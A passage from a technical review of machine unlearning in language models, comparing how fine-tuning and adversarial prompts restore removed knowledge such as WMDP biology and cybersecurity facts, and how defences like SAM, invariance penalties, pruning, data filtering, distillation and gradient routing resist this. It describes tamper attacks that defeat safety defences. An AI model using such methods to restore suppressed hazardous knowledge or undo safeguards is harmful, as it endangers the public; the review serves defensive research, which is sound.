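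They found one apparent case of the ideal, forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic. A method that updates only influential weights cut the forget-set score to 27.8%, and training on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. But the retain-set score had dropped from 65.5% to 51.4%, a large loss for a result described as non-catastrophic. This retraining also used none of the forget set, whereas in their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of it was enough to restore performance. The result therefore supports little more than their own description of the forgetting as "seemingly irreversible".

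A larger problem with their definition of reversibility is that training on the forget set can teach its contents afresh, so even a model first trained without that set might reach the original model's score and count as "reversible". Some of their retrained models did better on the forget set than the original had, with scores as high as 83.8%. They suggest that unlearning may have strengthened useful features, but the models may simply have learned more from the extra training.

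### Hidden, taught again or repaired

A score can rise after retraining for three reasons. The model may have kept the knowledge, the retraining may have taught it, or the retraining may have repaired a general skill, such as answering in the right format. The best way to tell these apart is to give the same retraining to a model trained only on the retained data.

Here are some invented scores for the 20 novelists in V, on questions with four options.

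| | Before training on T | After training on T |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 92% |
| Retain-only model | 27% | 33% |
| Unlearned model A | 28% | 74% |
| Unlearned model B | 5% | 33% |

The retain-only model gained 6 points although it had never been trained on these birthplaces. Perhaps it learned from the questions in T that the longest option is often right, or the facts were not as independent as the company thought. Model A finished 41 points above it, which is strong evidence that A had kept many of the birthplaces. With only 20 questions the margin of error would be wide, so a real test needs more.

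Model B's 28-point gain only brought it level with the retain-only model, so the gain is not evidence of a serious leak. At 5%, Model B had scored far below chance, probably because it refused or wrote nonsense, and the retraining taught it to answer multiple-choice questions again. The company should therefore compare final scores rather than gains, and also test retained facts that are not in the retraining data. In the experiment by Xu, Yue and colleagues, training on the forget set alone raised the retain-set score from 6.2% to 65.0%, so much of the recovery was evidently a general repair of the model.

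A model can also appear to resist relearning because it is damaged. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU version's accuracy on the forgotten WMDP questions rose by about 27 percentage points, while models whose general behaviour had collapsed recovered little. Ranking the models by recovery alone would therefore have put the damaged ones first.

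If the fine-tuning data include the tested facts, the final score is little evidence of whether the model had forgotten them, but the speed of relearning can still help. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned several unlearned models on the TOFU forget set and compared them with a retrained model, which is the baseline needed to judge speed. The answers returned quickly after unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO or training on "I don't know". The paper's own method, DareU, slowed their return but was still less resistant than retraining.

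A model may still contain a secret even if it behaves like a model that was never trained on it. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a small test model so that it no longer produced a secret it had memorised. During fifty steps of training on related text, the probability of the secret stayed below 0.003. It also stayed low in a randomly initialised model that had never been trained on the secret. Yet a probe, a simple classifier that looks for traces of memorisation in a model's activations, still identified the edited model perfectly, and one step of training on the secret itself restored it.

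A company that can't afford a retain-only model can use the same substitutes as in question-based tests, either similar facts that the model never knew or a pair of smaller models, only one of which has learned some invented facts. But Deeb and Roger's birthday results suggest that facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove. Whichever control the company uses, it should train every model with the same examples, number of steps and set of learning rates, and record scores throughout the run, because recovery can peak early and then fade.

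## Training a model to resist relearning

Fine-tuning quickly undoes most unlearning. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reversed NPO within ten steps. Sijia Liu, in *Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compares this to a boy who hides the rubbish in his room instead of taking it out, and a dog that soon finds it after sniffing a small sample. Several teams have therefore tried to build this attack into the unlearning process, so that the forgetting survives later changes to the weights.

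### A game against an opponent

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, describe unlearning as a game. The trainer chooses the weights θ, and an opponent then adds a small change δ that undoes as much of the forgetting as possible. The trainer wants the weights that do best against the worst such change:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ) ] + λ ℓ_r(θ)

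As before, ℓ_f is the forgetting loss and ℓ_r is the retention loss. The number ρ limits the length of δ, and therefore the strength of the attack the model is trained to resist.

Nobody can try every possible δ in a model with billions of weights. Fan and colleagues therefore treat the loss near θ as a straight slope. If g is the gradient of the forgetting loss, the worst change of length ρ points directly uphill:

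δ = ρg / ‖g‖

Each training step then works as follows.

1. Calculate g on a batch from the forget set.
2. Add δ to the weights temporarily.
3. Calculate the gradient of the forgetting loss again, at the shifted weights.
4. Return to the original weights, and update them with this second gradient plus λ times the gradient of the retention loss.

This is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which researchers first developed to help models generalise. It needs two gradient calculations on the forget set per step instead of one. Substituting δ into the loss gives approximately ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖g‖, so SAM penalises a steep slope as well as a high loss.

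An example with a single weight w shows why the slope matters. Suppose the forgetting loss has two valleys. Near w = 1 it is 25(w − 1)², and near w = 3 it is 0.1 + (w − 3)². A trainer who minimizes only the loss at w chooses the first valley, because its lowest point is 0 rather than 0.1. If fine-tuning then moves w by 0.2, the loss rises to 25 × 0.04 = 1 in the sharp first valley, but only to 0.14 in the flat second one. A trainer who instead minimizes the worst loss within ρ = 0.2 of w therefore chooses the flat valley. A larger shift can still undo the forgetting, since moving w by 1 would raise the loss there to 1.1.

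### Results on WMDP

Fan and colleagues made Zephyr-7B unlearn biology from WMDP, then fine-tuned it on a few texts from the forget set. Before unlearning, the model answered about 64% of the biology questions correctly and scored about 58% on general knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | General knowledge | Biology after unlearning | After 20 texts | After 60 texts | After 20 texts, three passes |
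|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |
| Gradient difference | 43 | 27 | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 46 | 28 | 35 | 56 | 47 |
| RMU | 57 | 34 | 61 | 64 | 64 |
| RMU with SAM | 57 | 34 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

SAM clearly helps NPO against the smallest attack, but an attack with 60 texts restores most of the lost accuracy. Some of those texts may contain answers, though 60 could hardly teach a model enough biology to explain the whole recovery. SAM does little for RMU, which Fan and colleagues attribute to RMU changing only three layers while the attacker can change all of them.

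Most of the drop in general knowledge comes from NPO, which alone reduced the score from about 58% to 44%. Other ways of smoothing the loss, such as averaging over random shifts or averaging the weights from several points in training, also made NPO more robust, but none did better than SAM. Models trained with NPO and SAM also resisted adversarial prompts better than those trained with NPO alone.

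The results also depend on ρ. In a test on the Harry Potter books, ρ = 0.001 gave little protection, and ρ = 0.1 cut the score on retained text from 35 to 24. Even with the best setting, 0.01, relearning brought the score for reciting the books back up to 58 out of 100, compared with 68 for plain NPO.

### Preparing for fine-tuning tasks nobody foresaw

A company that publishes a model cannot know whether its users will fine-tune it on arithmetic, film reviews or legal contracts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, borrow an idea from invariant risk minimization, which looks for a model that is already at its best in several different settings. They treat a fine-tuning task as one such setting and minimise

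ℓ_u(θ) + κ (dL/dw at w = 1)²

Here ℓ_u is the usual unlearning loss, including its retention term, and L is the loss on an ordinary fine-tuning dataset. The number w is an imaginary multiplier on the model's output, fixed at 1. If the derivative is zero, scaling the output slightly up or down would not improve the model on that task. The penalty is meant to make fine-tuning on such tasks interfere less with the forgetting. This argument is indirect, because the penalty controls a single derivative while fine-tuning can change billions of weights. The case for the method therefore depends on experiments.

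Wang and colleagues used only one dataset for the penalty, a collection of school maths problems. They then fine-tuned the unlearned Zephyr-7B on six tasks, five of which the penalty had not used, including sorting news articles and detecting paraphrases. After plain RMU, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose from 32% to an average of 58% during fine-tuning. With the invariance penalty, it rose only from 32% to 35%. The model learned the new tasks about equally well with or without the penalty. Adding two more datasets to the penalty did not help.

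Wang and colleagues measured the angle between the change that unlearning made to the weights and the change that fine-tuning made afterwards. A cosine of −1 would mean that fine-tuning moved the weights in exactly the opposite direction to unlearning, and 0 that it moved them at a right angle. The cosine was −0.41 after NPO and, as they had hoped, closer to 0 after NPO with the penalty, at 0.09.

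On BBC news articles, how well the penalty works depends on the measure. Without it, fine-tuning on a commonsense task raised an NPO model's recitation score from 2.5 to 57.3, almost the original 58.4. With it, the score stayed at zero. But the protected model still scored 48.7 on questions about the forgotten articles, while models retrained without those articles have scored only a little over 30.

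The method is also weaker when the attacker has the forgotten material. After fine-tuning on 60 texts from the forget set, RMU with the penalty had 46% biology accuracy, compared with 40% for RMU with SAM, which trains directly against this kind of attack.

### Disturbing the activations

Latent adversarial unlearning trains a model to forget while adversarial changes are made to its internal activations. Yuan, Jin and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024), after finding that automatically optimised prompt endings could recover forgotten knowledge for 55.2% of questions, even when the attacker had no access to the unlearned model's weights.

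In the attack stage of training, an optimiser finds vectors that bring back the forgotten answer when added to the model's activations. In the defence stage, the trainer keeps adding those vectors and adjusts the weights until the model forgets the answer anyway. The attack perturbs the activations for particular inputs, whereas SAM perturbs the weights.

Yuan and colleagues added this training to two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO). They report that it improved unlearning by over 53.5% and reduced knowledge of neighbouring subjects by less than 11.6%. Adversarial prompts recovered nearly twice as much forgotten knowledge from models trained without it.

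These results measure robustness to prompts, which may not carry over to fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested a related method, latent adversarial training, against their six fine-tuning tasks. Average biology accuracy after fine-tuning was 36%, a small improvement over 39% for plain NPO.

### Unlearning along the minor directions

In May 2026, Xiao and colleagues proposed an explanation for why relearning is so fast. They recorded a model's activations on the forget set and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, while each of the many minor ones accounts for little.

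Standard methods mostly change how the model represents the forget set along the dominant directions. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along those directions, but much less along the minor ones. For a simplified, linear version of training, Xiao and colleagues derive the share of the change that relearning reverses:

recovered share ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ²T)

Here σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. For example, if cσ² = 0.1 along a dominant direction, 30 relearning steps reverse 95% of the change. Along a minor direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same 30 steps reverse only 3%.

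Minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the average activation direction and the top few principal components from each activation before calculating the forgetting loss. This pushes more of the change into the minor directions. MCU works with RMU or with a loss called MLP Breaking, which turns the outputs of the feed-forward layers away from their original direction. Another method, CIR, filters the dominant components out of the gradients instead, and can be combined with MCU.

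The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the held-out facts (V) after retraining on the others (T). Guessing would give about 25%. The last row is the resistant combination that did much better than RMU in this test.

| | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| With MCU | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| With SAM | 47.4 | 48.5 | 47.4 |
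| With CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| With CIR and SAM | 28.5 | 31.4 | 36.9 |
| With CIR and MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

CIR accounts for most of the reduction in scores. MCU alone lowers them by only one to four points, and it helps more when combined with CIR. The paper describes SAM's benefits as limited and inconsistent, yet on biology SAM alone did far better than MCU alone, and on cybersecurity CIR with SAM gave the best result. The paper prints identical figures for MLP Breaking with SAM on cybersecurity and on dates, including the general knowledge score, so one set is probably a copying error. V contains only about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions, too few for differences of three or four points to mean much.

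The evidence for why MCU works is stronger than the evidence for how it ranks against other methods. When Xiao and colleagues removed 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones, the cybersecurity score after retraining was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone. The benefit therefore seems to come from removing the dominant directions in particular. MCU also lowered the cybersecurity scores of two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, after retraining.

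They also tried an attack designed to defeat MCU, training the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on T. Accuracy on V reached only 28.7% for cybersecurity and 28.0% for biology. This is a useful check on whether MCU resists only one standard procedure, although a real attacker who had the original model would not need to attack the unlearned one.

### Weights that fine-tuning leaves alone

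In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) explain robustness to relearning in terms of individual weights. In a linear layer, the gradient for each weight is scaled by the activation that feeds into it. If an input is active on text about Orlovec but inactive on a customer's documents, fine-tuning on those documents will hardly change the weights attached to it. Their method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), sets to zero the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set.

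The test used TOFU and a Llama model with 1 billion weights, with a retrained model as a control. The last four columns of the table show how much of the forgotten answers the model can reproduce. The attacker fine-tunes the model on retained text, forgotten text, or both.

| | Usefulness after unlearning | Before attack | Retained text | Forgotten text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
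| NPO | 0.487 | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.561 | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| FRP, protecting retained weights | 0.494 | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.138 | 0.201 |
| FRP, no protection | 0.384 | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.104 |

The milder version of FRP is about as useful as NPO before the attack and leaks much less after it. The stronger version resists the attack almost as well as the retrained model but is about a third less useful. Both leak most when the attacker has text from both the forgotten and the retained data. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' explanation, since forgotten text makes the silent inputs active again.

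FRP also caused a large loss of general knowledge in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model tested on WMDP cybersecurity. The model's general knowledge score fell from 78.8% to 66.8% with FRP, but only to 78.2% with RMU. However, after fine-tuning on retained text, cybersecurity accuracy was lower with FRP, at 41.7%, compared with 55.2% with RMU and 58.3% originally.

### Tamper-resistant training and its record

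Tamirisa and colleagues proposed an earlier defence, tamper-resistant safeguards (TAR), in 2024. During training, TAR repeatedly fine-tunes the model as an attacker might, then adjusts the starting weights so that the safeguard survives the attack. Simulating whole attacks prepares the model for longer ones than SAM's single step does, but every simulation takes computation.

Wang and colleagues compared the cost and the results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The biology score after fine-tuning is an average over their six tasks.

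| | General knowledge | Biology after unlearning | Biology after fine-tuning | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.4 | 72 | 71 | – |
| NPO | 56.8 | 27 | 39 | 15 |
| Latent adversarial training | 57.8 | 28 | 36 | 21 |
| TAR | 58.6 | 28 | 30 | 7,442 |
| NPO with invariance | 57.7 | 27 | 30 | 118 |

TAR took more than five days to match what the invariance penalty achieved in two hours. Both methods held up well under fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning tasks were harmless and were not meant to restore the biology knowledge.

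Defences have done much worse against deliberate attacks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of attack, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR and latent adversarial training. For every model, at least one attack raised the score for harmful answers above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while reducing general ability by no more than a tenth. The benchmark measures whether models refuse harmful requests, so it is only indirect evidence about unlearning, but it shows that a defence can look strong until someone tunes the attack.

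Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attacked the models, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps.

### Larger attack budgets

The min-max objective covers only weight changes no longer than ρ. Fan and colleagues used ρ = 0.01, while Chen and colleagues found that NPO alone moved the weights of their smaller model by about 0.75. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but a real fine-tuning run probably moves the weights by more than ρ very early. Any resistance beyond that distance is an experimental result that the objective does not guarantee.

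MCU has a similar limit. In the example with a minor direction, the formula predicts that relearning reverses 3% of the change after 30 steps but 95% after 3,000. Xiao and colleagues argue that relearning would reverse less than this in practice, because different training texts pull in different ways along the minor directions and their effects largely cancel out, however long the training lasts. That argument applies to an attacker with related material, such as the facts in T, but not to one who has the forgotten facts themselves.

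*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) tested its own defence, margin calibration, on a model with 1 billion weights that had unlearned 10% of TOFU. Across a hundredfold range of attack budgets, the model's overlap with the forgotten answers never exceeded 0.33, while rival methods approached full recovery. A retrained model of that size scored 0.38 in Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' tests. Margin calibration's result is among the most encouraging so far, but the proof behind the method only limits how far an attacker can restore the forgotten answers, and that limit rises with the attack budget.

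Many evaluations report results for only one attack budget. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* used 50 documents and five passes for every model, and acknowledges that a stronger attack would recover more from all of them. Its results can rank methods at that budget, but they do not show how robust any method is in absolute terms. A different budget can also change the ranking. In Fan and colleagues' table, NPO with SAM is 13 points better than plain NPO after 20 texts but only 8 points better after 60, so another defence could easily overtake it between those two budgets.

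Attacks with the same stated budget can produce different results. Fan et al. and Wang et al. both attacked a Zephyr-7B model unlearned using RMU with SAM, making one pass over 60 forget-set texts. Biology accuracy rose from 34% to 60% in Fan et al. but only to 40% in Wang et al. The attacks may have used different learning rates, or the teams may have tuned SAM differently, and either difference could matter more than the choice of defence.

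No defence can hold against an unlimited training budget, since any model can learn Orlovec's birthplace afresh. A more reasonable goal is to make restoring the fact take as much work as teaching it to a model that never knew it. To check this, the company can repeat its comparison with a retain-only model at larger and larger budgets until both models learn the fact. If it sells fine-tuning but keeps the weights private, it can limit customers to the budgets it has tested, but it cannot enforce a limit once it publishes the weights.

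## Filtering, distillation and separable training

If a model never learned a fact, anyone who wants it to know that fact must teach it from scratch. A company that can pay for training can aim for such a model, instead of defending weights that already hold the fact. It can split the training data so that a deletion affects only part of it, filter the data before training, train a fresh model to copy one that has undergone unlearning, or reserve some weights for knowledge it may want to delete.

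### Retraining one shard at a time

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), a form of exact unlearning that avoids full retraining. A developer splits the training data into shards, with each example in only one, and trains a separate model on each shard. The models then vote on every answer. With ten equal shards, deleting an example means retraining only one model, on about a tenth of the data, because the other nine weren't trained on it.

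Slicing reduces the work further. Training on a shard starts with one slice of its data and adds the others one by one, with the weights saved before each addition. Retraining can then start from the last save made before the deleted example was added.

The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If K deletions fall at random on S equal shards and the company handles them together, the share of the data it must retrain on is, on average,

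1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

With ten shards, this is 10% for one deletion, 65% for ten and 96% for thirty. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding saves time only with fewer than about three requests per shard. Even a single person's request can cause the same problem, because if 20 pages about Orlovec are scattered at random across the shards, deleting them affects 88% of the data on average. The company could put everything about her in one shard, but only if it can find all those pages before training.

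With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 requests on shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on pictures of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced that loss to about two points, but the guarantee doesn't cover the data used to train the starting model.

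Later work shows the same trade-off. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026), increasing the number of shards from 5 to 200 cut a small film-review classifier's retraining time from 0.195 seconds to 0.0035, but accuracy fell from 80.7% to 78.6%. *IDSISA* (2026) lets the shard models learn from one another to try to recover accuracy. An example can then influence models trained on other shards, so deleting it exactly requires retraining every model it may have influenced.

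The original guarantee also assumes that people choose what to delete without looking at the model. Orlovec breaks this assumption if she asks for deletion because the chatbot named her birthplace. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that a deletion guarantee can cover such requests if the company draws each shard independently of the others.

SISA is little used for large language models. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, attributes this to the special training pipelines and extra storage it requires. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) adds that every answer requires running all the shard models, and that these models differ more as the number of shards grows, which makes the combined model worse. A language model also needs to combine facts from different parts of its training data. If the sentence saying that Lucy is visiting John's house and the sentence saying that his house is in Washington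 fall into different shards, neither shard's model can infer that she is in Washington. Using fewer shards would help, but *SoK* (2026) notes that each deletion then costs more. For a training run that cost $100 million, retraining one of ten shards would still cost about $10 million.

### Filtering out a subject before training

A company that knows which subject it wants to exclude can remove the relevant documents before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for the biology knowledge that WMDP tests, using a two-stage filter.

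1. A program keeps every document that contains fewer than two terms from a blocklist. A language model had drawn up the list from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. About 92% of the main training documents pass at this stage.
2. A small classifier, which the team trained partly on examples labelled by experts, reads the rest and rejects those that score above a threshold.

According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* summary, the blocklist had about 6,000 terms and the pipeline handled over 400 million documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The stronger of the two filters skipped the classifier and dropped everything the blocklist caught, about 8.4% of the main training documents. The weaker one used the classifier only on data for the last stage of training.

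O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP, which they used to test biology knowledge, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a second test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the second test.

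The team mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that pushes activations on harmful text at right angles to their original direction. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple choice before any attack, but its effect quickly wore off when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores did not change. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the biology text that the filter was meant to exclude, over ten times as much as earlier defences withstood.

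O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a large attack. It took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, since building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. That seems right for unpublished laboratory know-how, but less so for published research papers, which anyone can collect.

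Filtering does not stop a model from using information in the prompt, which matters more as chatbots search the web for themselves. When the team gave the models a research abstract that contained the answer, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, so the two defences complement each other. However, neither defence, alone or combined with the other, withstood fine-tuning and a helpful abstract together.

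The team also added documents containing false biology to the training data, hoping to make the model's ignorance more durable. This did not clearly help, and fine-tuning on those documents often raised the WMDP scores. Filtering out toxic text has had mixed results too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without any specific knowledge.

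Filters can remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, Stanford and elsewhere, tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing tokens reduced medical ability with less damage to other abilities than removing documents did. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, the effect on medical ability was about as large as that of a 7,000-fold cut in training computation.

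### What the leading laboratories have disclosed

By mid-2025, several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained exactly what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked the result. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI describes in general terms filters that reduce personal information in the training data, and classifiers that help keep out harmful material such as sexual content involving minors.

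In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch with and without the flagged documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the other tests. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. The absolute drop was only 2.9 percentage points, in a model that knew little about the subject even without filtering.

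A classifier that does well on artificial test documents may not filter real training data well. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, was the best detector on artificial documents. But when they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, a model trained on the remaining data answered the weapons questions slightly more accurately than one trained without filtering, probably because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. They left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

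Neither experiment establishes how well filtering would work on a much larger model. Such a model may infer some of the missing material from ordinary chemistry and biology, and a filter broad enough to prevent this would make the model less useful to scientists. Filtering is easier to justify for a company that publishes its model's weights, because it can't rely on monitoring what people ask.

### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

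Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers use it to make smaller models that cost less to run. Lee, Foote and colleagues found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (NeurIPS 2025) that it can also produce a student without the knowledge that was suppressed in the teacher.

Their first experiment tests whether perfect behaviour is enough.

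1. Train a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text. Korean is the knowledge to remove.
2. Train an "oracle" of the same design on the English text alone.
3. Train the first model to match the oracle's probabilities in both languages, until almost no difference remains.
4. Train a randomly initialised model to match the oracle in the same way.
5. Fine-tune all three on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates, and record the fastest recovery.

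The model that had once known Korean regained it quickly, although its outputs had been practically the same as the oracle's. The fresh student learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The results were similar when the team removed multiplication and division from models that could also add and subtract. So a model can meet the target that Cong and colleagues set for unlearning, which is to give exactly the answers that the retained data support, and still hold the forgotten knowledge in its weights.

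In practice, there is no model trained without the unwanted material to copy, so Lee and colleagues used unlearned models as teachers. The students relearned the material much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen it. A company needs to label less than 0.01% of the original training data to carry out the unlearning. The student can then learn from unlabelled text because it copies the teacher's predictions, not the text itself.

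The student's quality depends on the teacher's. On arithmetic, the RMU teacher kept 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the forgotten operations. A teacher trained to make its predictions on the forget set as uniform as possible scored 80% and 1.3%, and its student resisted relearning better.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. They call this UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). The student starts from

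θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.20 plus 0.06 times a random number. A larger α made relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80% of the computation.

That saving may be overstated, because Lee and colleagues measured computation in training steps. Each distillation step also needs the teacher's predictions, which by a common rule of thumb add a third to the step's computation. Including them would raise the figure to about 80 to 107%, unless the company had already saved the predictions.

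UNDO worked less well on WMDP. It made Gemma-2-2B more resistant to relearning but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance and MMLU scores. The team suspects that the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

The paper's first author, Bruce W. Lee, later drew a broader conclusion in a personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. He argues that training builds structure that serves many abilities, so removing one thoroughly means rebuilding much of the network. He suspects that no method will ever both take little compute and withstand a determined attacker. He thinks robust removal requires heavy damage to the model but isn't guaranteed by it, so someone must still test the repaired model. He accepts that low-compute suppression may be enough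 for lesser risks.

His prediction goes further than the experiments, which covered a few methods on small models. Forget-Retain Pruning has since come close to a retrained model's resistance, though it also made the model less useful, which fits his point about damage. His practical advice is easier to accept. A company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one can unlearn first with little extra work.

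### Reserving weights that can be deleted

Another approach is to decide during training where the model will store what it learns about a subject. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) control which weights each piece of text can change. They add spare neurons to the network, steer what the model learns from chosen tokens into those neurons, and delete them after training. They then briefly train the model on retained text to repair the damage.

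They tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million weights and a collection of children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest or tree. When they labelled only some of those stories, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, and the removal held up better after retraining on 64 stories from the forget set. The model also got worse at the stories it was meant to keep.

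The method can beat filtering with the same labels, which Cloud and colleagues explain by "absorption". Once the spare neurons are good at predicting forest stories, they also help with the unlabelled ones. The network then makes fewer errors on those stories, so the rest of it learns less from them. In another test, the team routed only the token for "California" to one position in the model's activations, and tokens such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that position too.

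A virology test on a model with 700 million weights is less convincing. Deleting the reserved neurons at first hurt the model slightly more on ordinary text than on biology text. The remaining damage was larger for biology only after the repair and a very small attack, retraining on two biology documents (loss rose by 0.182 on biology text and 0.032 on ordinary text).

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduced an improved version of the method, selective gradient masking, which treats three kinds of text differently.

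- Text with a confident "forget" label changes only the reserved weights.
- Text with a confident "retain" label passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so that the model learns to work without them.
- Text without a confident label trains the whole network as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. To measure the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a small English and Spanish model and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. This leakage also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but current models are far larger.

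The more realistic test used Wikipedia, with biology as the target and labels from an automatic classifier. One filter removed biology articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At the same level of general knowledge, selective gradient masking left the model with less biology knowledge than either filter did. It needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability. The table shows how much fine-tuning it took to restore each model's biology knowledge to the level of a model trained on everything.

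| | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 |
| Filter for biology | 325 | 85 |
| Stricter filter | 350 | 92 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 |

The method has a large advantage over RMU but almost none over filtering, and some of that small advantage may come from its model being slightly weaker. When Shilov and colleagues compared their model with a filtered one that was equally good at general text, the two relearned biology at about the same rate in the later stages. The models had only 254 million weights, too few for a meaningful WMDP score, so they measured how well the models predicted biology text. They also expect their method to share filtering's weakness to information in the prompt.

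A single training run produces two models, so a developer could give the complete version to vetted biologists and the version without the reserved weights to everyone else.

### Comparing these options with changes made after training

| | Cost | What the company must know before training | Resistance to relearning | A deletion request that arrives later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | Several models to train and run, plus a shard for each deletion | How to divide the data | That of a retrained model | Built for it, if the company can find the examples |
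| Filtering | Under 1% extra computation in *Deep Ignorance*, but only as part of a full training run | The subject, and how to recognise it | Up to 10,000 steps at 6.9 billion weights | Needs a new training run |
| Distillation after unlearning | Up to about the cost of retraining | Nothing | Close to retraining in small models; weaker evidence on WMDP | Possible, with another distillation |
| Selective gradient masking | About 5% extra computation in a full training run | The subject, with labels for part of the text | About the same as filtering, at 254 million weights | Only for subjects with reserved weights |
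| NPO, RMU and similar methods | Usually minutes to hours | Nothing | Often tens to hundreds of steps | Possible at once |

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* found no method in the last row that produces the equivalent of a retrained model, and argues that hazardous knowledge and planted backdoors require that equivalence.

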